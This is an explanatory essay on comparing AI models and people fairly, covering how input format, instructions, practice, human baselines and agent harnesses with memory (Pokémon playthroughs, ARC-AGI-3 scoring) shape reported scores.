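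GPT-5 gave the same answer in both formats to 62.7% of the questions. Its overall scores in the two formats were 80.4% and 63.2%. Two unrelated test-takers with those scores would give the same answer to about 53% of the questions, with both right on 51% and both choosing the same wrong option on another 2%. A correct answer in one format is therefore fairly weak evidence that the model will answer correctly in the other.

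### Why one gap does not predict another

Hua and colleagues compared the results of eight models tested on both SEAM and TokenSwap. The models' text scores on the two benchmarks correlate at 0.811 and their scores with pictures at 0.914, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The gaps correlate at −0.028, so models with a large gap on one benchmark did not tend to have a large gap on the other.

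The high figures are unsurprising, since a strong model tends to do well on any test in any format. But the gap between a model's scores with pictures and with text can vary widely from test to test. InternVL2.5-8B scored 37.4 points lower with pictures on TokenSwap's everyday objects, but 1.3 points higher with pictures on SEAM. If gaps generally vary like this, testers couldn't measure a model's "picture penalty" once and add it back to its scores on other tests. They would have to measure it separately for each kind of material, such as X-rays.

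Eight models are too few to establish that the two gaps are unrelated. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.7 to +0.7. Some of the small gaps on SEAM also come from models that could barely do the tasks in either format. InternVL2.5-8B scored 32.4% with text and 33.7% with pictures, where guessing gives 25%, so a change of format could not have lowered its score much. The correlation does not rule out a general penalty, but it gives testers no reason to assume one.

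### Spoken questions

It is also hard to keep everything else equal when comparing speech with text. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) reported that GPT-5 solved 74.8% of a set of mathematics problems in text, while OpenAI's voice model GPT-realtime solved 6.1% in speech. Because these are different models, the 69-point difference does not isolate the effect of modality. The size of the gap also depends heavily on which text model is used for comparison. In *τ-Voice* (2026), a test of voice agents on practical tasks, the best agent completed 51% of the tasks in clear audio. Working in text, GPT-5 scored 34 points higher, but the older GPT-4.1 scored only 3 points higher.

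Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* by giving four models the same questions in writing and as recordings. All four did worse with speech. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni scored 72.7% on written reasoning problems and 59.9% on spoken ones, but it scored only about 3 points lower on a spoken version of MMLU than on the written one.

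Most of the loss in reasoning came from one type of problem, in which a chain of people say whether others are lying and the model must work out who tells the truth. In a more detailed test, Qwen2.5-Omni's score on these problems fell from 89.6% in text to 52.0% in speech, about what guessing would give. On navigation problems it scored 58.0% in both. People might also find these chains harder to follow by ear than on paper, but the study did not test people.

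Mishearing could explain such a loss, so Hsu and colleagues also transcribed the recordings and gave the transcripts to the language model. The score on reasoning problems rose to 67.4%, recovering more than half of the loss. But transcripts lowered the score on the spoken MMLU by 11 points. A transcript changes a question's layout as well as its channel, for example by losing the markers that separate the answer options, and the researchers caution that they cannot separate the two effects.

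Speech can also contain more than text. On questions where stress, intonation or background sound may matter, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with the recording than with text alone, although part of that difference came from how it formatted its answers. The written version of these questions leaves out relevant facts, as the picture of the chessboard does.

### Grid puzzles as numbers and as pictures

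Format matters most when researchers compare a model with people who took the test in another format. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a well-known case. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People see the colours, while models usually receive tables of numbers that stand for the colours.

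In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC, both as numbers and as pictures. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% as numbers but only 5.6% as pictures, while people solved 73% as pictures. When o3 could write and run Python code, which let it use image-processing software, its score on pictures rose to 29.2%. All three models date from 2025, so these figures do not describe current models.

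The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer. When o3 worked from numbers with Python, its performance overstated its competence. About 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people, though some of the human rules were too unclear to classify. In one puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted shapes partly by the numbers that stood for their colours. The designers meant these numbers to be arbitrary, and a person looking at red and blue shapes has no such order to use. When o3 worked from pictures with Python, its performance understated its competence. It stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%.

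Reading the picture seems to be the main obstacle. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) reports that models confuse a cell of a 20-by-20 grid with its neighbours, and that they do better with text and pictures together than with either alone. But pictures are not harder for every system. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) trained an image-processing model only on ARC puzzles drawn as pictures, and it solved 60.4% of the original test.

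A result from late 2026 reverses the order. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, consists of small games without instructions. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave the opening level of one game to Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the model received the screen as 4,096 numbers, it kept running into walls and used 200 to 300 actions without finishing. When it received a picture of the same screen, it finished in 12 to 24 actions, compared with about 10 for people. This was a single trial in each format, so the exact numbers mean little, but the difference is very large.

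The two tasks make different demands, which may explain the reversal. A ConceptARC answer is wrong if a single cell is wrong, and numbers specify every cell exactly. Solving a maze depends on seeing which areas connect, which is hard to do from a list of 4,096 numbers. The model was also newer, which may have contributed. Whatever the cause, neither numbers nor pictures are a neutral format for puzzles of this kind.

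Test makers often leave language out of such tests to be fair to speakers of different languages. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asks whether this makes the tests unfair to language models, since even a five-year-old has the benefit of 500 million years of evolution in visual processing. The objection is sound if the aim is to measure reasoning, but it doesn't apply if the aim is to find out whether a model can handle what people see.

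### How to put the scores on one scale

Researchers who have scores in two formats still need a way to compare models. The absolute gap is the simplest, but it treats a fall from 90% to 70% like a fall from 50% to 30%. Hua and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the loss by the text score:

relative gap = (text − pictures) / text.

This still gives credit for guessing. A model that guesses on a four-option test scores about 25%, so a third measure could divide the loss by the text score minus 25 percentage points. The table applies all three measures to results from TokenSwap.

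| Model | Text, % | With pictures, % | Absolute gap, points | Relative gap | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5 | 88.4 | 4.2 | 5% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4 | 92.6 | 5.7 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 69.3 | 22.0 | 24% | 33% |
| InternVL3-1B | 50.2 | 28.4 | 21.8 | 43% | 87% |

GPT-4o and InternVL3-1B have almost the same absolute gap between text and picture scores, but GPT-4o keeps two thirds of its above-chance accuracy with pictures, while InternVL3-1B keeps hardly any. Correcting for chance is therefore better when the comparison includes weak models. No version of the gap shows which model is best with pictures. Gemini 3 Flash has the smallest absolute gap of all 42 models, partly because its text score is lower, but Claude Opus 4.6 answers more of the questions with pictures correctly.

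Another approach is to test each system in its best format, and some theories of machine intelligence include this in their definition of ability. For ConceptARC, that means comparing o3's 77.1% on numbers with people's 73% on pictures. This approach suits a question about ability only if the format adds no useful information. The colour numbers did add useful information for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tester must also choose the format in advance, using separate questions.

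Choosing the best format for each question after seeing the results inflates a model's score, because the model gets several chances to guess correctly. Van Sprang and colleagues measure a model's unused potential by the share of questions it solves in at least one of their three formats. For DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny on MMLU, that share is 68.6%, although the model scored between 25% and 30% in each format, close to guessing. Three independent random guesses among four options would include the right answer on about 58% of questions.

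For most purposes, a separate score for each format is more useful than any single number. A company that wants a telephone assistant needs the score on speech, and one that wants an AI to operate software from screenshots needs the score on pictures. Readers can calculate any of the gaps above from the separate scores, but they can't recover the scores from a gap alone. Averaging the scores is harder to justify. For o3 on ConceptARC, the average would be 41%, which hides how well it solves the puzzles as numbers and how badly it solves them as pictures.

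## Two language tests: instructions, practice and a format that suits one side

The same question in the same format can test two test-takers differently if only one of them knows what the examiner wants. People who join an experiment get an explanation and usually some practice, while researchers have often given language models only the test item. Researchers have also given models the advantage, by asking people to do the exact task the models were trained on.

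### Nested sentences

An English verb agrees with its subject, even when other nouns come between them. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", "holds" agrees with "man", although "cabinets" is closer, and "are" agrees with "keys". The clause about the man is inside the clause about the keys, so a reader has to keep track of two subjects at once. Many linguists regard *recursion*, the ability to put phrases inside phrases of the same kind, as a hallmark of human language.

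Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on such sentences. They compared the model's probabilities for "holds" and "hold" and counted the answer as correct if the right form was more probable, so guessing would score 50%. In short sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are red", the largest model was almost perfect. With three more words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", all four models scored below 50% on one of the eight combinations of singular and plural nouns, the one in this example. They usually gave "hold" the higher probability, which fits the plural nouns on either side of "man". The researchers concluded that models of this type fall short in recursive processing.

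The human results came from an earlier experiment in Italian, reported in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). Over two sessions, 61 psychology students in Milan each read 540 sentences, shown one word at a time at two words per second. The students knew that some sentences contained errors and pressed a key when they noticed one. Each session began with 40 practice sentences built from different words, and after every sentence the students saw on screen whether they had answered correctly. Even so, they did only marginally better than chance on the hardest verb, the equivalent of "holds" (p = 0.028, so guessing alone would produce a result this far from chance about 3 times in 100).

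GPT-2 had no instructions, practice or feedback. Andrew Lampinen therefore repeated the comparison in a 2024 paper, giving two versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion weights, either two or eight example sentences in the prompt. Lappin reports in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) that the small version with two examples did at least as well as people overall and better on the more complex sentences. The large version did better than people on almost all the nested structures, and both versions improved further with eight examples. Lampinen noted that two examples contain less information than the students received.

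Chinchilla is also a larger model than GPT-2, so the examples were not the only change. But size alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Millière notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) that GPT-3, though larger than Chinchilla, did no better than chance on the hard sentences when given no examples. Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers and found that, even after the practice session, they seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure.

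With some experience of the task, both people and models did better than chance, and without it both struggled, so the results no longer support the original contrast between people who can handle nesting and models that cannot. Lampinen's result does not show that Chinchilla knows grammar better than the students, because the students saw each word for only a quarter of a second and could not reread it, while a model has the whole sentence available when it predicts the verb. Oh and Linzen (2025), whom Lappin cites, attribute the models' advantage on most linguistic tasks to this perfect access to earlier text. The students might have made far fewer errors with the sentences on paper and no time limit.

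### Guessing the next token

Researchers were comparing language models with people on tasks such as answering questions, although developers had trained the models only to predict the next token. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) considered this unfair to the models, so in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* they tested people on next-token prediction.

The 60 participants were staff and advisers of the researchers' laboratory and members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour. On a website, each player worked through a random passage of web text, entering the token that seemed most likely to come next. The site accepted only valid tokens, and it showed the correct one after each guess before the player moved on to the next. The players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right on average, while GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, which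 has less than a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3, scored higher than every player. Practice made little difference. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and they scored between 26% and 32%.

Some of the gap may come from the tokens, because the players had not studied how the software divides text. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell how much of that reduction was due to the tokens, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do. An earlier study by Goldstein and colleagues, which used a podcast transcript, found a smaller gap, with scores of 28% for a group of 50 people and 36% for GPT-2.

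A single guess also leaves out most of what a predictor knows. A model gives a probability for every possible token, and researchers usually score these probabilities by *perplexity*:

perplexity = 2<sup>L</sup>, where L is the average of −log<sub>2</sub> (probability given to the correct token).

Perplexity is lower for better predictors, and one that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. No person can state a probability for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so in a second game 54 people saw two tokens at a time and rated how likely each was to be the real one.

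A probability can be calculated from such comparisons. Suppose only "mat", "floor" and "sofa" could come next, and a player finds "floor" half as likely as "mat" and "sofa" a quarter as likely as "mat". The probability of "mat" is then 1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4), or about 57%. Shlegeris and colleagues used a small version of GPT-2 to pick the alternatives, so that players did not have to compare every token in the vocabulary. People were again worse than the small GPT-2 by this estimate.

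This second result is weaker evidence than the first. Players could choose only among 11 values between 1% and 99%, and some found the scoring rules hard to understand. The researchers acknowledge that the human score probably partly reflects how badly people put numbers on their confidence. The models' perplexity rose significantly when the researchers rounded the models' answers more coarsely, so the answer format matters for models too.

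A more basic objection is that the task is unnatural for people. Readers anticipate words, but they hardly ever have to name the next one, let alone a fragment of it. A model outputs its predictions directly, whereas a player has to turn a vague expectation into an explicit choice, so someone who scores badly on a first attempt may still be an excellent proofreader.

Shlegeris and colleagues note that people wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 did. Writing coherently requires only one reasonable continuation, while prediction requires weighing everything a stranger might have written. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that the models' greater general knowledge, which also helps with prediction, may have affected the result. The experiment therefore supports the claim that even small models predict web text token by token better than people do, but not that they had a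 better command of language.

### Species-fair comparison

Psychologists who study animals have long faced the same difficulty. *Thinking Animals*, a review of a book on animal cognition, points out that the same task is not always the same test for different species. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the term "species-fair" from this field and recommends that testers allow for each side's limitations before concluding that either lacks an ability.

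One way to make a comparison fairer is to give the machine a human limitation. Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make an image-recognition program label a cat as a dog. Researchers put a model of the human retina in front of such programs and looked for changes that would still fool them. The changes they found made the cat look like a dog to people too, at least when they saw it briefly, so the original difference had come partly from the eye and the screen.

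Testers can also impose a machine's limitation on people. One program had to choose from a fixed list of labels, which helps explain why it labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, participants agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.

Sometimes the two sides need different materials. Researchers who study how rewards affect learning give rats water and human adults money, because money doesn't motivate rats. Similarly, a fairer version of the token game might ask people for whole words and combine the model's tokens into words before scoring.

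Fair testing can also confirm a difference. A chimpanzee that never learns to speak may simply have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some signs but never learned its grammar, which is much better evidence of a missing ability than a failure to speak.

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers too often skip this step with language models. When a model succeeds, researchers ask whether it really has the ability, but they take its failures at face value. Millière and Rathkopf define *anthropocentric bias* as judging models by human standards without justification, and they describe two forms of it.

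*Auxiliary oversight* means overlooking the possibility that something other than a lack of ability caused a failure. A test's demand is auxiliary if it lowers the score but is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. For example, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether models are sensitive to the difference between "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Models often did better when the researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to the two sentences than when they asked it which was better English. The question adds an auxiliary demand, because answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from following grammar.

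*Mechanistic chauvinism* means denying that a model has an ability because its method differs from the one people use. If a model has learned a general procedure for addition, it can add, even if no person adds that way. Millière and Rathkopf would not say that a model can add if it has only memorized a list of sums, because it would fail on new ones.

The human side of a comparison can be biased too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", which means scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what people can do. The GPT-2 study comes close to this with the phrase "Unlike Humans" in its title, because the students barely beat chance on the hardest verb after two practice sessions and hundreds of rounds of feedback.

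### Telling help from leakage

A prompt can also give a model too much help. Eight nested sentences with correct verbs illustrate the rule being tested, so a model might learn the rule from the prompt. Its success would then show that it learns quickly, not that it already knew the grammar. Defenders of a model might also explain away every failure as caused by some auxiliary demand.

A dispute that Millière and Rathkopf describe shows how hard it can be to decide which skills are part of the ability being tested. Models did well on letter puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?", but worse on versions with a shuffled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without tools. Both sides accept the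 scores but disagree about whether counting is part of the ability. A tester has to decide that before running the test, because afterwards it is tempting to choose the definition that gives the preferred answer.

Experimenters can check whether examples have given away the answer:

- **Change the words.** The practice sentences in Milan shared no vocabulary with the test, so the students could not succeed by remembering particular nouns and verbs.
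- **Use easier examples.** If sentences without nesting help a model as much as nested ones do, the examples have probably conveyed what the task is and not how to solve it.
- **Try to teach an invented rule.** If the same number of examples teaches a model an arbitrary rule equally well, they might also have taught it the real one.
- **Vary the help on both sides.** Testing people and models both with and without practice shows how much each gains from it.

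The invented rule adapts a method from research on the inside of models. To find out whether a model represents grammar internally, researchers train a small program, called a probe, to read grammatical information from the model's internal activity. The probe might learn the grammar by itself during this training. Millière describes how Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this by also training probes on randomly shuffled labels, which contain no grammar to find. They called the difference between the two scores *selectivity*:

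selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

For the nested sentences, the control might be a rule that the verb is plural whenever the first noun begins with a vowel. Suppose a model given two examples scores 95% on English agreement and 55% on the invented rule. Two examples were evidently too few to teach it an unfamiliar rule, so it probably knew the English one already. Scores of 95% and 90% would not show whether it already knew the English rule, since it could have learned either rule from the examples. The control works only if the two rules are about equally hard to learn.

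In Lampinen's experiment, the evidence suggests that the examples helped Chinchilla understand the task rather than giving away the answers. There were only two, and Millière and Rathkopf report that models also succeeded on sentences with deeper nesting than the students had faced. The students also started poorly, and they had 80 practice sentences and feedback throughout, so anyone who dismisses Chinchilla's success because it had examples would have to dismiss theirs too.

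### Choosing and testing the people

A fair comparison also needs a good *human baseline*, the score of a stated group of people on the same test. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends giving people and machines the same test items and recruiting enough participants who are new to the task. Ivanova's 2025 guidelines for testing language models emphasize controlled experiments and checks that a test measures the ability it is meant to, according to the summary by Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*.

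Testing beginners can conflict with matching the amount of practice that people and models have had. Beginners show how well people do at first sight, while practised people come closer to showing what people can do. A model that has trained on the task for months has no human counterpart. In the token game, even five hours of practice was tiny compared with the models' training, so the flat scores do not show how well people would do after years. Reporting scores from before and after practice would at least let readers see whether they are comparing the model with beginners or with practised people.

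Ying and colleagues found that many tests of "human-like" behaviour lack a human baseline and rely on answers chosen by their makers. They gave 117 people 30 questions from each of nine such tests, on subjects such as irony, moral judgement and social situations. The participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The official answer for "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was "unsupportive", but people rated the remark 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average.

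A model that scored 90% on this test would appear far better than people, even though it had only matched the labels more often. But part of the disagreement may come from the format, because the participants rated the answers on sliders instead of picking one. Ying and colleagues limit their advice to tests of whether a machine responds as people do. Answers in mathematics are right or wrong whatever most people think, so a mathematics test needs human responses for the baseline but not for the answer key.

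### Matched instructions in 2026

Giving both sides the same instructions does not always close the gap. Lappin describes an experiment by Ilinykh and colleagues (2026) in which people and five models, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o, received the same instructions and wrote stories about the same sequences of film images. The researchers scored each story on five measures of coherence, such as whether characters persist throughout, and averaged the results. People scored 0.50, while the models scored between 0.32 and 0.45.

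The researchers then gave the models and a new group of people longer instructions, which drew attention to every image and encouraged more detail. People scored 0.48 this time and the models between 0.38 and 0.46, so the best model trailed by 0.02 instead of 0.05. Unlike with GPT-2, a lack of instructions cannot explain the remaining difference. But a higher score means only that a story is more coherent by these five measures. The models did better than people on one of them, how closely the characters matched the pictures. Stronger models have since appeared.

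The longer instructions raised Llama 4 Scout's score by 0.06 and lowered Qwen3-VL's by 0.04. Qwen3-VL tied with GPT-4o under the short instructions and trailed it by 0.05 under the long ones. A ranking based on only one version would partly reflect which model the wording suited.

Extra material can also affect people and models differently. In another 2026 experiment that Lappin describes, Jang and colleagues asked people and models to rate how natural a sentence sounded, with or without seeing a picture first. The picture pulled the models' ratings towards the middle of the scale but hardly changed the people's. Jang and colleagues suggest that people find it easy to ignore a picture when judging a sentence, while models process it as part of the context. An experimenter who showed both sides the picture to be fair would change the test mainly for the models, and would have to test both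 sides without it to find this out.

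## Pokémon: memory and tools outside the model

An extra picture or a few example sentences can change a model's answer to one question, but the harness matters more in a task that takes days, because it also determines what the model remembers. Since early 2025, several developers have streamed language models playing the Pokémon role-playing games. The player leads a character through towns, caves and mazes, trains creatures to fight, and wins eight badges before facing the last opponents, the Elite Four and the Champion. Children regularly finish these games, but a playthrough produces far more text than fits in a model's context window.

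David Hershey of Anthropic more or less invented the test with Claude Plays Pokémon. He told Engadget that the aim was to see how Claude handles work that lasts a very long time (*Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*).

### What each model received

Hershey's published starter version takes a screenshot, reads data from the game's memory and sends both to Claude. *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* lists what the streamed version added, including a collection of notes and a second instance of Claude as a critic. Even with this help, Claude often mistook its own character for another one on the screen.

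Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, built a similar project for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which played Pokémon Blue, a near-copy of the Pokémon Red that Claude played. Gemini received a text map and screenshots labelled in more detail than Claude's. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, these aids were a real advantage because both models were poor at reading the screen. At the time, Gemini had taken about 68,000 actions and Claude about 215,000. Logan Kilpatrick of Google announced that Gemini had five badges and the next best model three, "though with a different agent harness", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue*.

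Zhang also changed the harness while Gemini was playing. According to the project's question-and-answer page, quoted in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, this was not cheating because the project was still in development. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later described the method as repeated refinement of the harness with a human involved. With this method, Gemini became the first AI system to complete Pokémon Blue, and later finished Pokémon Crystal without losing a battle. These results were therefore partly due to a person who watched where the model got stuck.

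| Model and game | Information and help | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in early 2025, Red | Screenshots, data from the game's memory, notes, a critic | Unfinished after about 215,000 actions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue | Labelled screenshots, text map, harness changed during the run | Finished |
| o3 and GPT-5, Red | More help than Claude had | Finished in 18,184 and 6,470 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Red | Anthropic's harness | Eight badges, then stuck at 230,000 steps |
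| Claude Fable 5, FireRed | Screenshots only | Finished |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FireRed | Screenshots only | Finished |

The step counts for o3 and GPT-5 come from TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*, and those for Opus 4.5 come from *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up*. A step is one turn of the harness's loop, so a model needs far fewer steps if its harness lets it send a whole route in one turn than if it can send only one button press. The ratio of 230,000 to 6,470 steps therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 was 36 times as efficient.

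Comparisons within one project are more informative. Zhang raced Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro on Pokémon Crystal. The newer model won all 16 badges and finished the game, while the older one won four, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. An anonymous experimenter ran Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Hershey's basic harness. *Research Notes* describes the attempt and stresses that results depend strongly on the harness and its tools.

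The two FireRed runs of 2026 did without the extra information about the game. FireRed is a remake of Red, and both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished it using only the screen image. These runs are the closest to comparable so far, but Anthropic did not publish how many steps or attempts Fable 5 needed, or what the run cost. "Vision-only" also refers only to the input, and each model still needed some way to retain information through a game much longer than its context window.

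### How the notes work, and how a mistake stays in them

*Claude Plays Pokemon* and *The Blackout Strategy* describe how Claude's harness did this:

1. The harness sends Claude the current screen and game data.
2. Claude replies with a button press or another command. The harness carries it out and adds the result to the conversation history.
3. After a set number of turns, the harness asks Claude for a detailed summary of its recent progress.
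4. The summary replaces the older history, which Claude can no longer see.
5. Claude continues from the summary and from its note files, which it can read and edit at any time. On entering a new town, for example, it might record the coordinates of the Pokémon Center, where creatures are healed.

Chat applications use a similar method, called *compaction*, when a conversation nears the limit of the context window, as Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* explains.

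Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reproduces a note in which Claude Opus 4.6 recorded that a basement wall was "CONFIRMED SOLID" along 20 squares. Suppose Claude had misread one screenshot and the wall had a gap. The next summary would drop the screenshot but keep the word "confirmed". Because Claude would then avoid the wall, it would never see evidence against the note, and it might search for an exit elsewhere for thousands of steps.

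The instructions in Hershey's harness could make such an error harder to correct, because they told Claude to rely on its notes instead of its knowledge from training. That knowledge had sometimes misled Claude. For instance, Claude knew that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City, so it sometimes looked for a way around the cave of Mt. Moon that stayed on Route 4.

A child can remember the same game without a harness that asks for summaries, because the child's memory of the last hour isn't erased at a fixed point. The child forgets most details and may be just as wrong about the wall, but probably remembers whether the check was careful or hasty, and might try the wall again out of boredom. Claude's files preserve exact coordinates for months, but contain only what Claude thought worth writing down.

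### Unfamiliar games, scored by the number of actions

Pokémon is also a flawed test because the internet is full of walkthroughs, so a model may know the solution to a puzzle before seeing it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that publishes the grid puzzles described earlier, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to try to remove both this problem and the differences between harnesses.

The test consists of 135 original games, of which 25 are public. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and accepts a few keys, an undo command and clicks. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar objects, and nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reactions give no advantage. In the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation defines intelligence as efficiency and measures it by the number of actions a player needs on first meeting a game:

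score for a level = (*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>, where *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the system took.

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A cap slightly above 100% keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15.

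These rules can give a lower score to the system most people would call the better player. A system that plays the first three levels as efficiently as the baseline and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. One that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%.

The human baseline comes from paid members of the public, ten of whom tried each game. For each level, the foundation used the median result among the people who completed it, so 100% is the standard of a typical successful player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester would score 48%. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people finished each game, not that anyone could finish them all.

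Because the score counts actions, Banwait points out, it isn't affected by how long a system reasons or how much computation it uses. People, however, had more reason to save time than moves. They had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and earned $5 for each one they solved, with no bonus for using fewer moves, so it often made sense to press a key and see what happened. People paid to save moves might have set a stricter baseline.

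A run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The score therefore supports claims about how much experience a system needs to learn a game, but not about how much that learning costs.

### The same model with a different memory

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, although it had already finished FireRed. OpenAI examined Sol's attempts and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action but kept its past moves and brief notes about them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

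OpenAI then ran the same model on the public games with a new harness that kept the private reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens, partly because it no longer had to work out the game again before each move. OpenAI has an interest in showing that the first score was too low, and it didn't report a separate score for each change. But the weights were the same in both runs, so the 25-point gain came from the harness.

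The foundation now tests models in two ways. Its *standard harness* gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the visible notes that the model chooses to keep. The *Provider Adapter* uses the memory features designed by the model's developer, such as retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, so better memory helped more than any increase in reasoning did under the standard harness. At the highest setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

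Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the results for newer models that the foundation released in December:

| Model | Standard harness, % | Provider Adapter, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, 31 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. But Gemini 4 Argon solves almost everything when it can use its own memory features. The standard score evidently depends partly on how well a model writes down what it will need later, which is a useful skill but different from learning a new game.

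Astra needed both a better model and a suitable memory to reach 99.9%, contrary to the title of Constantin's (2026) article on the September results, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. With the standard harness, going from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, a larger gain than the adapter later added. Sol reached only 38.3% even with retained reasoning and compaction. That result was on the public games, but an unusually hard set of games is unlikely to explain it, because Sol had scored higher on those games than on the others under the official harness.

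Other experiments suggest that a full log helps more than notes. *PRO-LONG* (2026) gave a coding agent a complete log of its observations and actions, which it could search by writing programs. The agent scored 18.0 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the log than without it, whereas tools for writing notes added little. As the false note about the wall suggests, the reason may be that a model with a full log can check what it actually saw.

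Notes can still work well if the model keeps them carefully. An agent in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) stores confirmed rules and ruled-out hypotheses in files, and tests its guesses with short series of actions. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, running on a single graphics card and with no training on the test games.

### Whether notes and tools count

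Some people argue that a model's notes should count as part of its ability, just as a person who does long division on paper can do long division. They say the model decides what to write and how to use it, and better models do this better. Anthropic compares the notes that two of its models had written after the same number of steps in Pokémon. The earlier model recorded that Weedle is a caterpillar Pokémon that has poison. Opus 4.6 had three badges and a file of lessons from its own failures, such as which opponent to defeat quickly before it could use a sleep attack. OpenAI adds that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning, so a test that deletes that reasoning does not resemble how the models are used in practice.

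The opposing argument is that a harness can hide a missing ability. If a model needs files to recall what it did an hour ago, it has not formed a lasting memory, and some definitions of general intelligence count forming such memories as a separate ability. A harness may also rely on its designer's intelligence rather than the model's. To show how far this can go, the ARC Prize Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

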